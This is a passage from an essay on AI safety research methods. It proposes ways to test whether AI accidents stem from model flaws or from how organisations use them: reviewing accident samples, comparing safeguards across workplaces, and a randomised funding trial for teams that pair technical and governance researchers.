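Researchers could test much of this disagreement by taking a large sample of AI accidents and asking independent reviewers what would have prevented each one: a better model alone, better organisation alone, or only both together. If preventing a large share of the accidents required both, the critics would have a strong case. The sample would be somewhat biased in their favour, since public records mostly describe ordinary products in everyday use, and the disasters that worry many safety researchers have not happened.

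Another test would be to measure a safeguard in the laboratory and then in several workplaces with different users, managers and pressures. If it worked about equally well everywhere, engineers could reasonably develop such safeguards first and study the setting later. If the results varied widely, they would need to study the setting from the start. Bengio and colleagues found that test results often fail to predict behaviour elsewhere, which suggests that the results would vary, although better tests might close some of the gap.

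It is harder to find out whether mixed teams do better work. Comparing existing teams would be misleading, because the best researchers may attract partners from other fields most easily and would have done well anyway. A large funder could run a fairer trial. For example, Coefficient Giving, which made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, could offer a random half of willing applicants extra money for a governance partner, then check a few years later which teams' results companies and regulators had used.
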